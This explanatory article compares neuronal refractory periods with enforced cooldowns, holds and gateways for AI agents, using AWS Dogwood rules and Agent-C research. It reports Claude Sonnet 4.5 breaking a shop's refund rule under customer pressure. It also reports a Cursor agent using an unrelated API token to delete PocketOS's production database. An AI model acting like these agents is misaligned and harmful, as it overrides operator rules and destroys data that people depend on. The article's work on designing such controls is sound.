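# Enforced cooldowns for AI agents after high-impact actions, and the limits of the comparison with neurons

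## What is a refractory period, and what would its counterpart for an AI agent be?

A refractory period is the time just after a cell responds to a stimulus when it cannot respond again, or responds only to a stronger stimulus than usual. Nerve and muscle cells have one. In a typical nerve cell, the part when no stimulus can make it fire lasts one or two thousandths of a second.

An enforced cooldown is a proposed safeguard for AI agents that resembles the refractory period. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts on outside systems. After an agent did something with large or lasting effects, such as sending a payment, deleting files or deploying new software, a lock would stop it from taking any other high-impact action for a set time. Engineers already put several kinds of delay and limit on automated systems, but nobody appears to have published a test of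 a lock modelled on the neuron, so the comparison depends on an accurate account of how the neuron works.

### The nerve impulse

A neuron, or nerve cell, sends signals along a thin fibre called the axon. Each signal, called an action potential or spike, is a brief reversal of the voltage across the cell's outer membrane.

At rest, the inside of the cell is negative relative to the outside. *“Knowing It Before Blocking It,” the ABCD of the Peripheral Nerves* (Sonawane, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives a resting voltage of around −70 millivolts (thousandths of a volt); the online medical reference StatPearls (2026) gives −60. This voltage depends on an imbalance of ions (electrically charged atoms), which pumps in the membrane maintain by moving sodium out and potassium in. Sodium is therefore plentiful outside and potassium inside, and each will flow back if a channel for it opens. Channels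 are proteins that span the membrane, and many of them open or close depending on the voltage.

Signals from other cells push the voltage up a little, and usually potassium leaking out pulls it back down. But at a threshold, typically around −50 millivolts according to the textbook chapter *Propagated Signaling*, the incoming sodium current begins to exceed the currents going out. The incoming sodium raises the voltage, the higher voltage opens more sodium channels, and more sodium comes in. This cycle continues until the inside of the cell is at about +40 millivolts. A fraction of a millivolt can make the difference between no spike and a full one, and a stimulus far above the threshold produces a spike no bigger than one just above it.

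The voltage comes back down because the sodium channels shut off by themselves within milliseconds and a separate set of potassium channels, slower to open, lets potassium out. These potassium channels are also slow to close, so the cell stays slightly below its resting voltage for a few milliseconds.

### Why the cell cannot fire again at once

A neuron has a refractory period because of the way its sodium channels shut. *Propagated Signaling* describes the channel as having two gates. At rest, the activation gate is closed and the inactivation gate is open. A rise in voltage opens the activation gate quickly and closes the inactivation gate a little later, so sodium flows only briefly, while both are open. The channel is then inactivated, and raising the voltage further does not reopen it, because high voltage keeps the inactivation gate closed. The channel resets only when the membrane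 returns to its negative resting voltage, and the reset takes some milliseconds.

Biophysicists have recently revised their account of how sodium channels inactivate. Textbooks long described a ball on a chain, a piece of the protein that swings up and plugs the pore from inside. High-resolution structures then showed the supposed plug sitting well to the side of the pore. *A mechanistic reinterpretation of fast inactivation in voltage-gated Na+ channels* (Liu, Bassetto and colleagues, 2023) placed the real gate in two water-repelling rings at the inner end of the pore, which close after the "plug" has docked. In a follow-up, *Molecular Basis of Sodium Channel Inactivation* (2025), Bezanilla, Liu and colleagues attached a fluorescent marker to the moving parts and watched them in working channels. They found that a voltage sensor moves, the docking piece slides into place, the walls of the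 pore rotate, and the rings shut, all in less than two milliseconds. They call inactivation a molecular "kill switch". The interesting feature for the comparison with agents is that the same change of voltage that opens the channel also shuts it, with no signal from anywhere else.

The quantitative account of the recovery is much older. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, two Cambridge physiologists, worked on the giant axon of the squid, a fibre thick enough to take an electrode down its middle. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, wrote the membrane's conductance for sodium, a measure of how readily it lets sodium through, as

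g = g_max · m³ · h

where g_max is the largest possible conductance. The quantity m stands for activation and rises fast when the voltage rises. The quantity h is the share of the sodium pathways that are not inactivated, and it falls more slowly. At any fixed voltage h approaches its steady level exponentially:

h(t) = h_∞ − (h_∞ − h_0) · e^(−t/τ)

where h_0 is the starting value, h_∞ the steady level for that voltage, and τ a time constant. At rest h is about 0.6. During a spike it drops close to zero, and afterwards it climbs back. The recovery itself is smooth. What the cell does is less so, because a new spike needs enough restored pathways for the sodium current to win again.

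Hodgkin and Huxley calculated what would happen if a second shock, six times as strong as the first, arrived at various moments after a spike. *A companion guide to the Hodgkin-Huxley papers* (Brown, 2022) gives the results for an axon at 6 °C. After 5 milliseconds, with h at about 0.25, a second shock produces no spike. After 6 milliseconds, with h at about 0.35, it produces a small one. Spikes remain undersized at intervals of up to 10 milliseconds. The calculated curves agreed well with recordings from a real axon, both on how long the axon stayed unresponsive and on how the spike regained its shape. This agreement is good evidence for the equations because Hodgkin and Huxley had already fixed every constant from separate experiments at controlled voltages and adjusted nothing to fit. They cautioned that the equations described the time course of the changes but did not establish the mechanism.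 *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, a history of the field, points out that their papers never mention ion channels.

The absolute refractory period is the interval in which no stimulus, however strong, can produce a second spike. Brown attributes it solely to inactivated sodium channels, while *Propagated Signaling* also counts the potassium still flowing out. The accounts agree on the cause of the relative refractory period, which comes next. By then some sodium channels have reset, but potassium channels remain open and oppose any rise in voltage. A stronger stimulus than usual can overcome this, but the resulting spike is smaller because fewer sodium channels are available. According to Brown, the currents that experimenters use to force a spike in this phase are larger than any a living nerve receives, so in the body the absolute period in effect extends into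 the relative one.

Sonawane and colleagues give about 1–2 milliseconds for the absolute refractory period and 3–4 for the relative. *Propagated Signaling* gives 5–10 milliseconds for the two together. The duration also depends on temperature, and the cold squid axon has one of the longer refractory periods.

### What the refractory period does for the cell

The first effect of a refractory period is to cap the firing rate. If the absolute period lasts t seconds, the cell can fire at most 1/t times a second, which is 1,000 times for a period of one millisecond and 500 for two. The relative period usually keeps the rate well below this limit. A cell with faster ion channels can have a shorter absolute period and so fire more than 1,000 times a second. *Ultrafast action potentials mediate kilohertz signaling at a central synapse* (Ritzau Jost, Delvendahl and Rings, 2014) reports nerve terminals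 that fire in bursts of up to 1,500 spikes a second, with each spike only about a tenth of a millisecond wide at half its height.

The cap on firing rate also limits how much information the axon can carry, because nerves signal the strength of a stimulus by how often they fire. Heavier pressure on the skin, for instance, produces more spikes per second.

The refractory period's other effect is to keep a spike moving in one direction. A spike spreads because the sodium entering at one point diffuses both ways along the inside of the membrane and raises the voltage on either side. The textbook figure *Unidirectional conduction of an action potential* shows a spike that has reached the 2-millimetre mark on an axon. At the 1-millimetre mark, where the spike has just been, the sodium channels are still inactivated and the small rise in voltage cannot reopen them. The channels at 3 millimetres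 are not inactivated, so they open and the spike moves forward.

### The counterpart for an agent

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to deal with complaints. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, works out what the shop's policy allows and writes a reply. To do this it makes tool calls, which are requests to other systems, such as a query to the database for a delivery date. Most such queries do no harm if they are wrong. A high-impact action is a tool call whose effects are large or hard to undo, such as issuing a refund. A refund is hard to undo because the shop has to ask the customer for the money back once it is in their account.

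A cooldown is an enforced interval after a high-impact action during which the agent may not take another. Suppose the shop sets it at ten minutes. At 10:00 the agent requests a refund, which goes out immediately. Until 10:10, any further refund request fails, as does a request for any other high-impact action within the cooldown's scope, such as deleting the customer's account. The scope could be this one session, the agent as a whole or everything connected to the shop's bank account. Meanwhile, the agent can still read messages, check orders and draft replies.

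Two features of this lock come from the neuron. The action itself starts the lock, so a correct refund triggers it as surely as a mistaken one. While the lock lasts, an urgent request or a persuasive reason has no more effect than a large shock does in the absolute refractory period. A designer could copy the relative period as well. From 10:10 to 10:30, for example, a refund might need stronger evidence than usual, such as a courier's confirmation that the parcel is lost. Unlike the neuron's lock, which is part of the machinery that fires, the agent's would normally sit in separate software, a gateway between the agent and its tools that allows or refuses each call.

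Cooldowns are easy to confuse with three other controls. A hold delays a requested action so that someone can cancel it before it takes effect. A rate limit caps how many actions the agent may take in a given period. Human approval makes an action wait until a person agrees to it. If the agent requests two refunds a minute apart, a cooldown longer than a minute blocks the second, a hold delays each one, a rate limit allows both unless they exceed the cap, and human approval requires a person to agree to each.

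| Control | Refund requested at 10:00 | Refund requested at 10:01 | What ends the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute cooldown | Goes out at 10:00 | Fails; the agent can ask again from 10:10 | The clock |
| Ten-minute hold | Goes out at 10:10 unless someone cancels it | Goes out at 10:11 unless someone cancels it | The clock or a cancellation |
| Limit of six refunds an hour | Goes out at 10:00 | Goes out at 10:01 | No wait until the seventh request, then the clock |
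| Human approval | Goes out when a person agrees | Goes out when a person agrees | A person's decision |

A cooldown is most similar to a rate limit. A ten-minute cooldown and a limit of six refunds an hour allow about the same number of refunds over a working day, but the limit allows all six in the first few seconds, while the cooldown spaces them out. A cooldown is a rate limit of one action per period, as long as the period starts at the last action. If periods start at fixed times instead, such as 10:00 and 10:10, the agent can issue one refund at 10:09:59 and another a second later.

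A hold delays every refund before it goes out but does not space refunds apart, so the agent could request fifty in a minute and all fifty would go out ten minutes later if nobody stepped in. However, a hold lets a person stop the first refund, whereas a cooldown starts only after that refund has gone out. Approval requires somebody to judge the particular refund, while a cooldown involves no such judgement and ends by itself even if nobody has looked at anything.

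Nothing prevents a shop from combining them. It could ask for approval above a certain sum and apply a cooldown below it.

### Two hopes

People who find the idea attractive tend to have one of two things in mind, and it helps to keep them apart.

One purpose of a cooldown is to limit how often an agent can repeat an error, much as a refractory period limits how often a neuron can fire. Software repeats its mistakes because the cause stays in place. If a refund agent has misread the returns policy and believes that every late parcel earns a full refund, it will make the same mistake with the next late parcel. At one refund every two seconds, it would make 300 wrong payments in ten minutes. With a ten-minute cooldown after each refund, it would make one in that time and could make the next only when the ten minutes were up.

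A cooldown could also stop an agent from reacting to its own output, much as the inactivated stretch of axon stops a spike from running backwards. Suppose each refund triggers an automatic notice, and a copy goes to the inbox the agent reads. If the agent mistakes the copy for a new complaint, it issues a second refund, which triggers another notice. A cooldown that is still active when the first notice arrives blocks the second refund. But if the agent keeps the notice and returns to it after the cooldown ends, the loop can start again.

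The other hope is that a cooldown gives people time to step in, since an agent can act many times while a person reads a single message. Whether it does depends on the stopping time, which runs from a harmful action until someone or something has noticed it and stopped the agent. That includes the time it takes for a customer to question an unexpected payment or a program to flag an odd pattern, and then for a member of staff with the authority to switch the agent off to read and understand the alert. A cooldown caps the number of errors in an interval even if nobody is watching, but using the interval to step in requires someone or something to notice the problem. If the customer writes at 10:04 and a clerk shuts the agent down at 10:09, before the cooldown ends, the second refund never goes out.

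## How would the lock be built and enforced?

A cooldown needs a clock and a record of past actions, because whether a refund may go out at 10:01 depends on what happened at 10:00. The program is short, and most of the work is deciding which actions count as high-impact, when the clock starts, what the agent may not do during the cooldown, what the lock applies to, and what releases it.

### Five decisions

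The simplest way to define high-impact actions is to list tools by name. The online shop would list `issue_refund` and `delete_account` but not `find_order`. This works if each tool does only one thing, but not for a tool that can run any database command, because it could look up an address or erase every customer record. For such a tool, the gateway has to inspect the contents of each call. Inspecting the contents also lets the shop set a threshold by size, so that a $500 refund starts a cooldown and a $5 refund does not.

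The clock can start when the gateway lets the action through or when the outside system reports that the action is complete. These two moments may be a couple of seconds apart for a refund and twenty minutes apart for a deployment. The choice matters even for refunds, because an agent can send several requests before the first one completes.

A narrow lock blocks only a repeat of the same action, while a wide lock blocks every high-impact action. The wide lock would also stop an agent from deleting a customer's account after issuing a mistaken refund. But it can block repairs too. If an agent deploys faulty software and the lock prevents it from restoring the previous version, customers are left with the fault until the cooldown ends. The designer can exempt repairs but has to list them in advance, because an agent that could decide what counts as a repair could exempt any action.

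The lock's scope depends on which error the shop wants to prevent. Suppose forty customers are talking to forty copies of the agent. A lock on one conversation leaves the other thirty-nine copies free to make the same mistake. A lock on the shop's bank account stops all forty from making payments, including refunds that customers are owed. A lock on a single order prevents a double refund without delaying other customers, but it doesn't stop an agent that misreads the returns policy from making one wrong payment on each order.

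The lock usually ends after a set time. The shop could instead keep it on until an employee has reviewed the refund, which amounts to requiring human approval for whatever the agent does next.

Once the shop has made these choices, the lock has three states: ready, acting and locked.

```
state = READY

when the agent requests an action:
    if the action is not high-impact:
        allow it
    else if state is READY:
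        state = ACTING
        allow it
    else:
        refuse it

when a high-impact action succeeds, fails or times out:
    state = LOCKED
    unlock_time = now + cooldown

when the clock reaches unlock_time:
    state = READY
```

The gateway keeps one copy of this record for each conversation, each order or each bank account, depending on the scope. It has to check for READY and switch to ACTING in one indivisible step, because otherwise two requests that arrive together could both pass the check and go out. The ACTING state also needs a time-out, because a tool that crashes may never report a result, and the agent would then stay locked permanently.

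### Why the lock belongs in a gateway

The shop could try to avoid all this by adding a line to the agent's instructions that tells it to wait ten minutes after each refund. Most agents run on a large language model, a program that generates text, including tool calls. The model also receives the operator's instructions as text, alongside the customer's messages, and usually follows the instructions.

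*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how reliably agents follow rules in their instructions. In one task, a shop's agent was instructed to send refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A simulated customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal and threatened to complain. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, tried to send the refund to PayPal anyway. Across 17 shop tasks in which the customer wanted something forbidden, Sonnet 4.5 followed all the rules in four, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in about twelve. On 115 ordinary shop tasks, both models followed the rules more than 90% of the time.

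Newer models may do better, but a cooldown is meant for cases where the agent has already misread its instructions or accepted someone else's. Telling the agent to wait is a poor safeguard in those cases, because whatever caused the first error may also lead it to ignore the wait. A model also has no clock of its own, so it can only estimate how long it has waited unless a tool gives it the time.

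A gateway can enforce the lock without relying on the agent's judgement. The agent can request a refund, but the gateway holds the connection to the payment system and passes on only the requests its rules allow. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a gateway of this kind as part of AgentCore, its service for running agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the rules operate outside the agent's code, so a security team can change them without changing the agent. The gateway AWS describes blocks every call by default, and each rule allows a specific exception. A customer may persuade the agent to make a different request but cannot change the rules. The lock covers only calls that pass through the gateway, so an agent with another route to the payment system can bypass it.

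Several other products and research systems put the check outside the model. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another AWS service, which uses automated reasoning to block tool calls that violate a company's policies. *Tether* (2026) presents an engine that keeps a history of an agent's actions and monitors the agent at the level of processes, files and network calls. The chip maker NVIDIA has adopted Cedar, AWS's open-source language for access rules, for its agent sandbox OpenShell. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) explains that NVIDIA chose Cedar partly because it offers a path to rules about time.

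### A cooldown rule in Dogwood

Cedar cannot express a cooldown by itself because it gives the same request the same answer regardless of what came before. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar with conditions on an agent's past actions. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains that the interpreter checks the condition on past actions and adds the result to the current request as a fact. Cedar then evaluates the request as usual.

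AgentCore keeps the history as a list of events for each session, which is a series of calls that share an identifier. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* defines three kinds of event. The engine records a `request` for each authorised call, a `response` when the tool returns successfully, and an `error` when the engine denies a call or the tool fails. Rules can then query the list:

- `formerly within 10m` is true if a matching event occurred in the last ten minutes.
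- `count` gives the number of matching events in the window.
- `sum` adds up a field of those events, such as the amount of each transfer.

A fourth operator, `since within`, tests whether a condition has held since an earlier event. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the window can be at most 24 hours, which rules out a cooldown of several days. One engine can hold 25 rules of this type.

AWS's documentation includes a cooldown among its examples, with a wait of one minute between money transfers. Adapted to the shop and its ten minutes, the rule looks like this:

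```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopTarget___issue_refund",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<the shop's gateway>"
)
when temporal {
    formerly within 10m
        AgentCore::Action::"ShopTarget___issue_refund"::response{
            eventResource: resource
        }
};
```

The top part names the action to forbid, and the part after `when temporal` sets the condition that a refund has completed in the last ten minutes. Because the gateway denies by default, the shop also needs an ordinary `permit` rule for refunds, which the `forbid` rule overrides while the condition holds. To block account deletions as well, the shop would name both actions in the top part. If deletions should also start the cooldown, it would add a second rule triggered by a completed deletion.

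The word `response` is essential, though someone writing this rule for the first time might well use `request`, thinking that a refund request should start the clock. When a condition names the same action that the engine is deciding on, the history already includes the current request. With `request` in the rule, the engine would therefore count the first refund request of the day as one made in the last ten minutes and refuse it. It would refuse every later request for the same reason, so the rule would forbid the action permanently, as AWS warns.

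A rule can still use requests if it counts them and allows for the current one. AWS's example of a rate limit forbids a transfer when the number of requests in five minutes exceeds three. With a limit of one and a window of ten minutes, the same pattern gives a cooldown:

```
when temporal {
    exists (n: Long).
        (count for (t: Timepoint).
            where (formerly within 10m
                AgentCore::Action::"ShopTarget___issue_refund"::request{
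                    eventResource: resource
                } && tp(t))) == n
        && n > 1
};
```

The count includes the refund being requested, so the first refund brings it to one and the engine allows it. A second refund within ten minutes brings the count to two, and the engine refuses it.

The decisions below come from tracing the three rules by hand, using AWS's definitions of the events. The first refund takes three seconds to complete, and another request arrives one second after it starts.

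| Time | Event | Completed refund in last 10 min | Any request in last 10 min | More than one request in last 10 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | First request | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| 10:00:01 | Second request, first still running | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| 10:01:00 | Third request | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| 10:10:30 | Fourth request | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |

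The last row depends on whether refused requests count. By AWS's definitions, a denied call leaves an `error` event, not a `request`, so it does not extend the lock under either of the two working rules. If the refusal at 10:01:00 were recorded as a request, the counting rule would find two requests at 10:10:30 and refuse again, and an agent that retried every few minutes would stay locked out indefinitely. A designer who wants refused attempts to restart the cooldown can add a condition on errors. That condition would also restart it after calls that the gateway allowed but the tool failed to carry out, because AgentCore records both as the same kind of event.

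When the shop adds or changes a temporal rule, AWS also ends all open sessions, and each new session starts with an empty history. If a manager adjusts the cooldown at 10:05, the 10:00 refund no longer counts and the agent can issue another immediately. The same happens if the caller starts a new session for any other reason.

### When the clock must start

The second row of the table shows the weakness of starting the clock at completion. While the first refund is still running, the history holds no `response`, so the second refund goes out. AWS illustrated the same problem with a spending cap when it announced Dogwood, and InfoQ recounts the example. An agent that may transfer at most $5,000 in a given period requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment, before any has settled.

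| Transfer | Total if the rule adds up completed responses | Total if the rule adds up requests |
|---|---|---|
| First $2,000 | $0, allowed | $2,000, allowed |
| Second $2,000 | $0, allowed | $4,000, allowed |
| Third $2,000 | $0, allowed | $6,000, refused |
| Money sent | $6,000 | $4,000 |

The two rules differ by one word. The version that adds up responses works as long as the agent does one thing at a time, so testing it that way would reveal no problem. But agents often make tool calls in parallel. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) explains that AgentCore makes the authorisation decisions in a session one at a time. Even simultaneous requests therefore have an order, and the decision on the third transfer can take the first two requests into account. However, a decision takes far less time than a transfer, so all three decisions can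 be over before the first response arrives to be counted.

A cooldown fails in the same way, and by a wider margin. If a refund takes three seconds and the agent sends fifty refund requests in the first second, a cooldown that starts at completion lets all fifty through before it locks the agent. AWS advises callers to wait for a response before they send a request whose authorisation depends on it. This is weak protection, because it relies on the agent that the lock is supposed to restrain to do the waiting.

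Starting the lock at completion has another drawback. Suppose the bank pays the refund but the connection drops before its confirmation arrives. The tool reports an error, no `response` enters the history, and the lock never starts. The agent is then likely to try again, which would pay the customer twice. A lock that starts at the request would block the immediate retry, but it would also make the agent wait ten minutes to retry a refund that really did fail.

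The clock should therefore start no later than when the gateway lets the action through, but this is not enough for slow actions. If a deployment starts at 10:00 and finishes at 10:20, a ten-minute lock that began at the request ends before anyone can see what the deployment did. The acting state in the pseudocode deals with this by keeping the lock closed until the action finishes and then starting the ten minutes.

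In Dogwood, the shop can come close by using both working rules together. If a refund is requested at 10:00 and completes at 10:04, the rule on requests blocks until 10:10 and the rule on responses blocks from 10:04 until 10:14, with no gap. The twenty-minute deployment, if requested at 10:00, would leave a gap from 10:10 to 10:20. Closing that gap requires a request window at least as long as the slowest deployment, but then a deployment that fails in its first minute keeps the agent waiting for the whole window.

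### A threshold that decays

An agent's counterpart to the relative refractory period would be a requirement that is very strict just after a high-impact action and relaxes with time:

θ(t) = θ_0 + Δ · e^(−t/τ)

Here θ(t) is the score a request needs t minutes after the last high-impact action, θ_0 is the score it normally needs, Δ is the extra requirement immediately after an action, and τ is a time constant that sets how quickly the extra requirement fades. The exponential has the same form as the recovery of the sodium pathways in Hodgkin and Huxley's equations.

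Suppose a separate program compares each refund claim with the courier's records and gives it a score between 0 and 1. In ordinary times the shop requires 0.70. It sets Δ at 0.60 and τ at 14.4 minutes, so that the extra requirement halves every ten minutes. After a refund at 10:00, the requirement falls as follows:

| Time | Extra requirement | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 0.60 | 1.30 |
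| 10:10 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 10:20 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 10:30 | 0.075 | 0.775 |
| 10:40 | 0.0375 | 0.7375 |

No claim can score more than 1, so nothing gets through before 10:10. The single formula thus produces an absolute period of ten minutes followed by a relative one. A claim with a score s above 0.70 has to wait

t = τ · ln(Δ / (s − θ_0))

minutes. This comes to 10 minutes for a perfect score, 20 for a score of 0.85 and about 36 for a score of 0.75. A claim at 0.70 or below never gets through, because the requirement approaches 0.70 without reaching it. If Δ were 0.30 or less there would be no absolute period, and a perfect claim could go out immediately.

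The shop also has to decide how a second refund changes the requirement. If the agent issues one at 10:20, the shop could reset the extra requirement to 0.60 or add 0.60 to the remaining 0.15. Adding makes each refund in a quick series harder to issue than the one before, and here it would lengthen the absolute period from 10 minutes to about 13.

Unlike a plain cooldown, this scheme lets a well-documented claim through sooner than a doubtful one, but it depends on a reliable score. An agent that has misread the returns policy may be confident in its mistake, so the score should not be the agent's own estimate. A separate scoring program helps little if it relies on the same misreading.

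Dogwood's documented operators do not include an exponential, but two rules can loosen the lock in steps, with a full lock for ten minutes followed by twenty minutes in which a refund needs the courier's confirmation. The engine can look for the confirmation in the session's history and check that it concerns the same order, as AWS does in an example that allows transfers only to accounts the agent has looked up. The agent then cannot satisfy the rule just by claiming that a confirmation exists.

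AWS has published a graded rule in which an agent's permissions depend on how long a person has been away. In its example, AWS wants a private bank's agent to lose the right to trade after 15 minutes without contact from a human adviser. But the printed rule permits trades *unless* the adviser has been in contact in the last 15 minutes. This contradicts the accompanying table of expected results, which allows a trade 3 minutes after contact and denies one after 20.

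Mistakes like this are easy to make in rules about time, and harder to catch than in ordinary Cedar rules. Cedar's tools can analyse a set of rules mathematically, but InfoQ points out that this analysis doesn't work for rules with temporal conditions. Those rules have to be tested instead, which can be done in AgentCore's log-only mode, where the engine records what it would have decided without enforcing it. The tests should include simultaneous requests.

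### What researchers have tested

The closest published work on enforcement is Agent-C, a system that Kamath and colleagues built to make agents follow rules about the order of their actions. An operator writes a rule such as "before reading an order's details, confirm the customer's identity" in a small formal language. As the model produces a tool call, Agent-C adds the proposed call to the record of the agent's past actions. It then translates the record and the rules into logic and uses a solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy logical formulas, to check whether the rules can still hold. If they cannot, Agent-C discards the call and has the model produce another. It can back up to the start of the faulty call when the model's internal probabilities are accessible, but it has to prompt commercial models again.

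The team used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, and added tasks with customers who wanted something forbidden. The results for the shop, in per cent of tasks, were:

| Model | Kept all rules, ordinary tasks (without → with Agent-C) | Completed the task within the rules (without → with) | Carried out the forbidden request (without → with) |
|---|---|---|---|
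| Qwen3-32B | 37.7 → 100 | 25.5 → 53.3 | 13.7 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 → 100 | 76.5 → 80.5 | 29.4 → 0 |
| GPT-5 | 91.9 → 100 | 71.0 → 73.6 | 3.9 → 0 |

Agent-C's perfect scores for keeping the rules follow from its design, since it blocks any action that breaks a rule and the test used the same rules the team had given it. The increase in completed tasks is more informative, though it partly reflects the scoring, which counted a task as complete only if the agent broke no rule along the way. Still, it shows that a strict external check need not make an agent less useful. The check did slow the agents down, and with Qwen3-32B an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average instead of 333.

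A cooldown may not produce the same gain in completed tasks. If Agent-C rejects a call because the agent has not confirmed the customer's identity, the agent can confirm it and continue, but it can do nothing to make a refund acceptable before a cooldown ends. Agent-C's rules also concern the order of steps and contain no clock, so it is harder to require a ten-minute wait after a refund than to require confirming the customer before one. A developer might get around this by having a tool report the time since the last refund, because the rules can read values from tools.

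ReflexGrad (Kadu and Krishnan, 2026), a system for helping agents recover when they are stuck, has a feature called a cooldown. The agent makes small adjustments to its strategy every three steps and rethinks it fully after five poor steps in a row. After a rethink, both kinds of revision stop for five steps. In one example, an agent in a simulated household tries to heat a tomato on the stove, which the simulation does not allow. During the rethink, the agent identifies the problem and plans to use the microwave instead. The cooldown gives it time to carry out this plan before the low scores from the stove trigger further changes.

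This is close to the reverse of a safety lock, because the agent can act freely during the cooldown but can't change its mind. The whole system raised GPT-5's success rate on 134 household tasks from 46% to 88%, but that increase is weak evidence of the cooldown's own effect. Kadu and Krishnan tested how much three other settings mattered and kept the cooldown at five steps in that comparison.

No one appears to have published a test of a cooldown on an agent's high-impact actions. AWS documents how its rule works but gives no figures on what the rule prevents or delays. A direct test would not be hard to set up with the tools that Kamath and colleagues used. Researchers could plant a fault in the shop's agent, such as a misread returns policy, and send it the same stream of customers with and without the lock. They would count the wrong refunds the agent issues before a monitor stops it,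 and the correct refunds that arrive late.

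## Should the delay come before or after the action?

A cooldown has no effect on the action that starts it, so the shop's first wrong refund still goes out. The shop can tolerate one wrong refund, but some actions do all their damage at once, and a cooldown that starts afterwards can't prevent any of it.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to handle reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, which held its customers' live records. The company's founder published an account the next day (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

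The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them, it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk that PocketOS rented from the cloud host Railway. This required an API token, a string of characters that gives a program access to another company's systems, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it also allowed volumes to be deleted. The agent then deleted the volume with a single `volumeDelete` request to Railway, and the volume turned out to hold the live database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

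When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* cautions that a model generates such an explanation from patterns in its training data and the conversation so far, so it is weak evidence of why the agent requested the deletion.

The deletion also erased the volume's backups, and the latest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Farrant (2026) reported in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* that Railway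 had recovered it by Monday.

Railway could recover the data because it keeps separate off-site copies in case a data centre fails. In Railway's own account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab adds that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. PocketOS had no way of knowing that the data could be recovered when the database was deleted, and other companies can't count on getting theirs back. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a later case in which an agent deleted a finished season and the show could not air.

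Railway already had a safeguard against this kind of mistake. A customer who deleted a volume in the dashboard, Railway's control panel, had 48 hours to undo it. But when a program sent the same request through the API, Railway's interface for software, Railway deleted the volume immediately. Another customer had lost live data this way eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) described deleting the wrong volume through the API while trying to resolve a conflict between two volumes. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent because the API "bypasses this safeguard".

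After the PocketOS deletion, Railway gave API deletions the same 48-hour window. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the change for volumes on 1 May, while Abdelwahab wrote that it covered all deletions. The broader claim is doubtful. In June the user whoszsubham (2026), in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, asked Railway to restore a whole project deleted from the command line, and Railway replied that command-line and API deletions were still immediate and permanent. By August, however, it was telling customers who had deleted single volumes through the API that they had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The window may therefore cover volumes but not whole projects, unless the June reply was out of date.

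### What each delay would have changed

If Railway had enforced a one-day cooldown after every destructive request, it would still have deleted the database. Crane's account mentions no earlier destructive request by the agent, so no cooldown would have been active when `volumeDelete` arrived. Railway would then have blocked further deletions for a day, but the agent is not known to have attempted any.

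In the post, Crane complains that Railway had no "destructive-operation cooldown". If Crane meant a pause before the deletion, the complaint was justified, but that would be a hold rather than a cooldown.

A hold would very probably have saved the database. Crane wrote publicly to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so even a one-hour hold would have left about fifty minutes to cancel, if the agent could not approve its own request. Railway would have had to enforce the hold, because the agent called Railway's API directly with a token it was never meant to use.

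The loss probably came to light so quickly because the live service stopped working. During a simple hold, however, the database would have kept running and nothing would have seemed wrong, so Crane would have had to rely on a clear notice from Railway to find out about the request. The agent's request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits beginning `3d2c42fb`. A busy person who received that string and the word "delete" might well have let the request go through, on the same assumption that the agent had made. A useful notice would have identified the volume as the one holding the live database.

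### Soft deletion

Railway's 48-hour window is a form of soft deletion, which differs slightly from a simple hold because the data becomes unavailable at once but the host does not erase it until later. According to a Railway reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), the volume freezes for 48 hours, so nobody can browse it or attach it to a service in the normal way, and Railway emails a restoration link to the workspace's administrators. Following the link cancels the deletion and restores the volume as it was.

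With soft deletion, PocketOS would still have gone offline on Friday afternoon, but the outage would have alerted the company, which could have used the link to restore the data without a three-day wait. A simple hold avoids the outage but depends on somebody reading the notice. Soft deletion is usually safer, because a broken service is much harder to overlook than an email.

The method is well established in data storage. AWS's *Recover deleted volumes from the Recycle Bin* describes a bin that keeps deleted volumes until a set date, and NetApp's *How to use the Volume Recovery Queue* gives a default of at least 12 hours for NetApp's own systems. It also worked for one Railway customer. In *Volume restore button not working*, the customer accidentally deleted databases, received the warning email, and recovered the data after trying the link several times.

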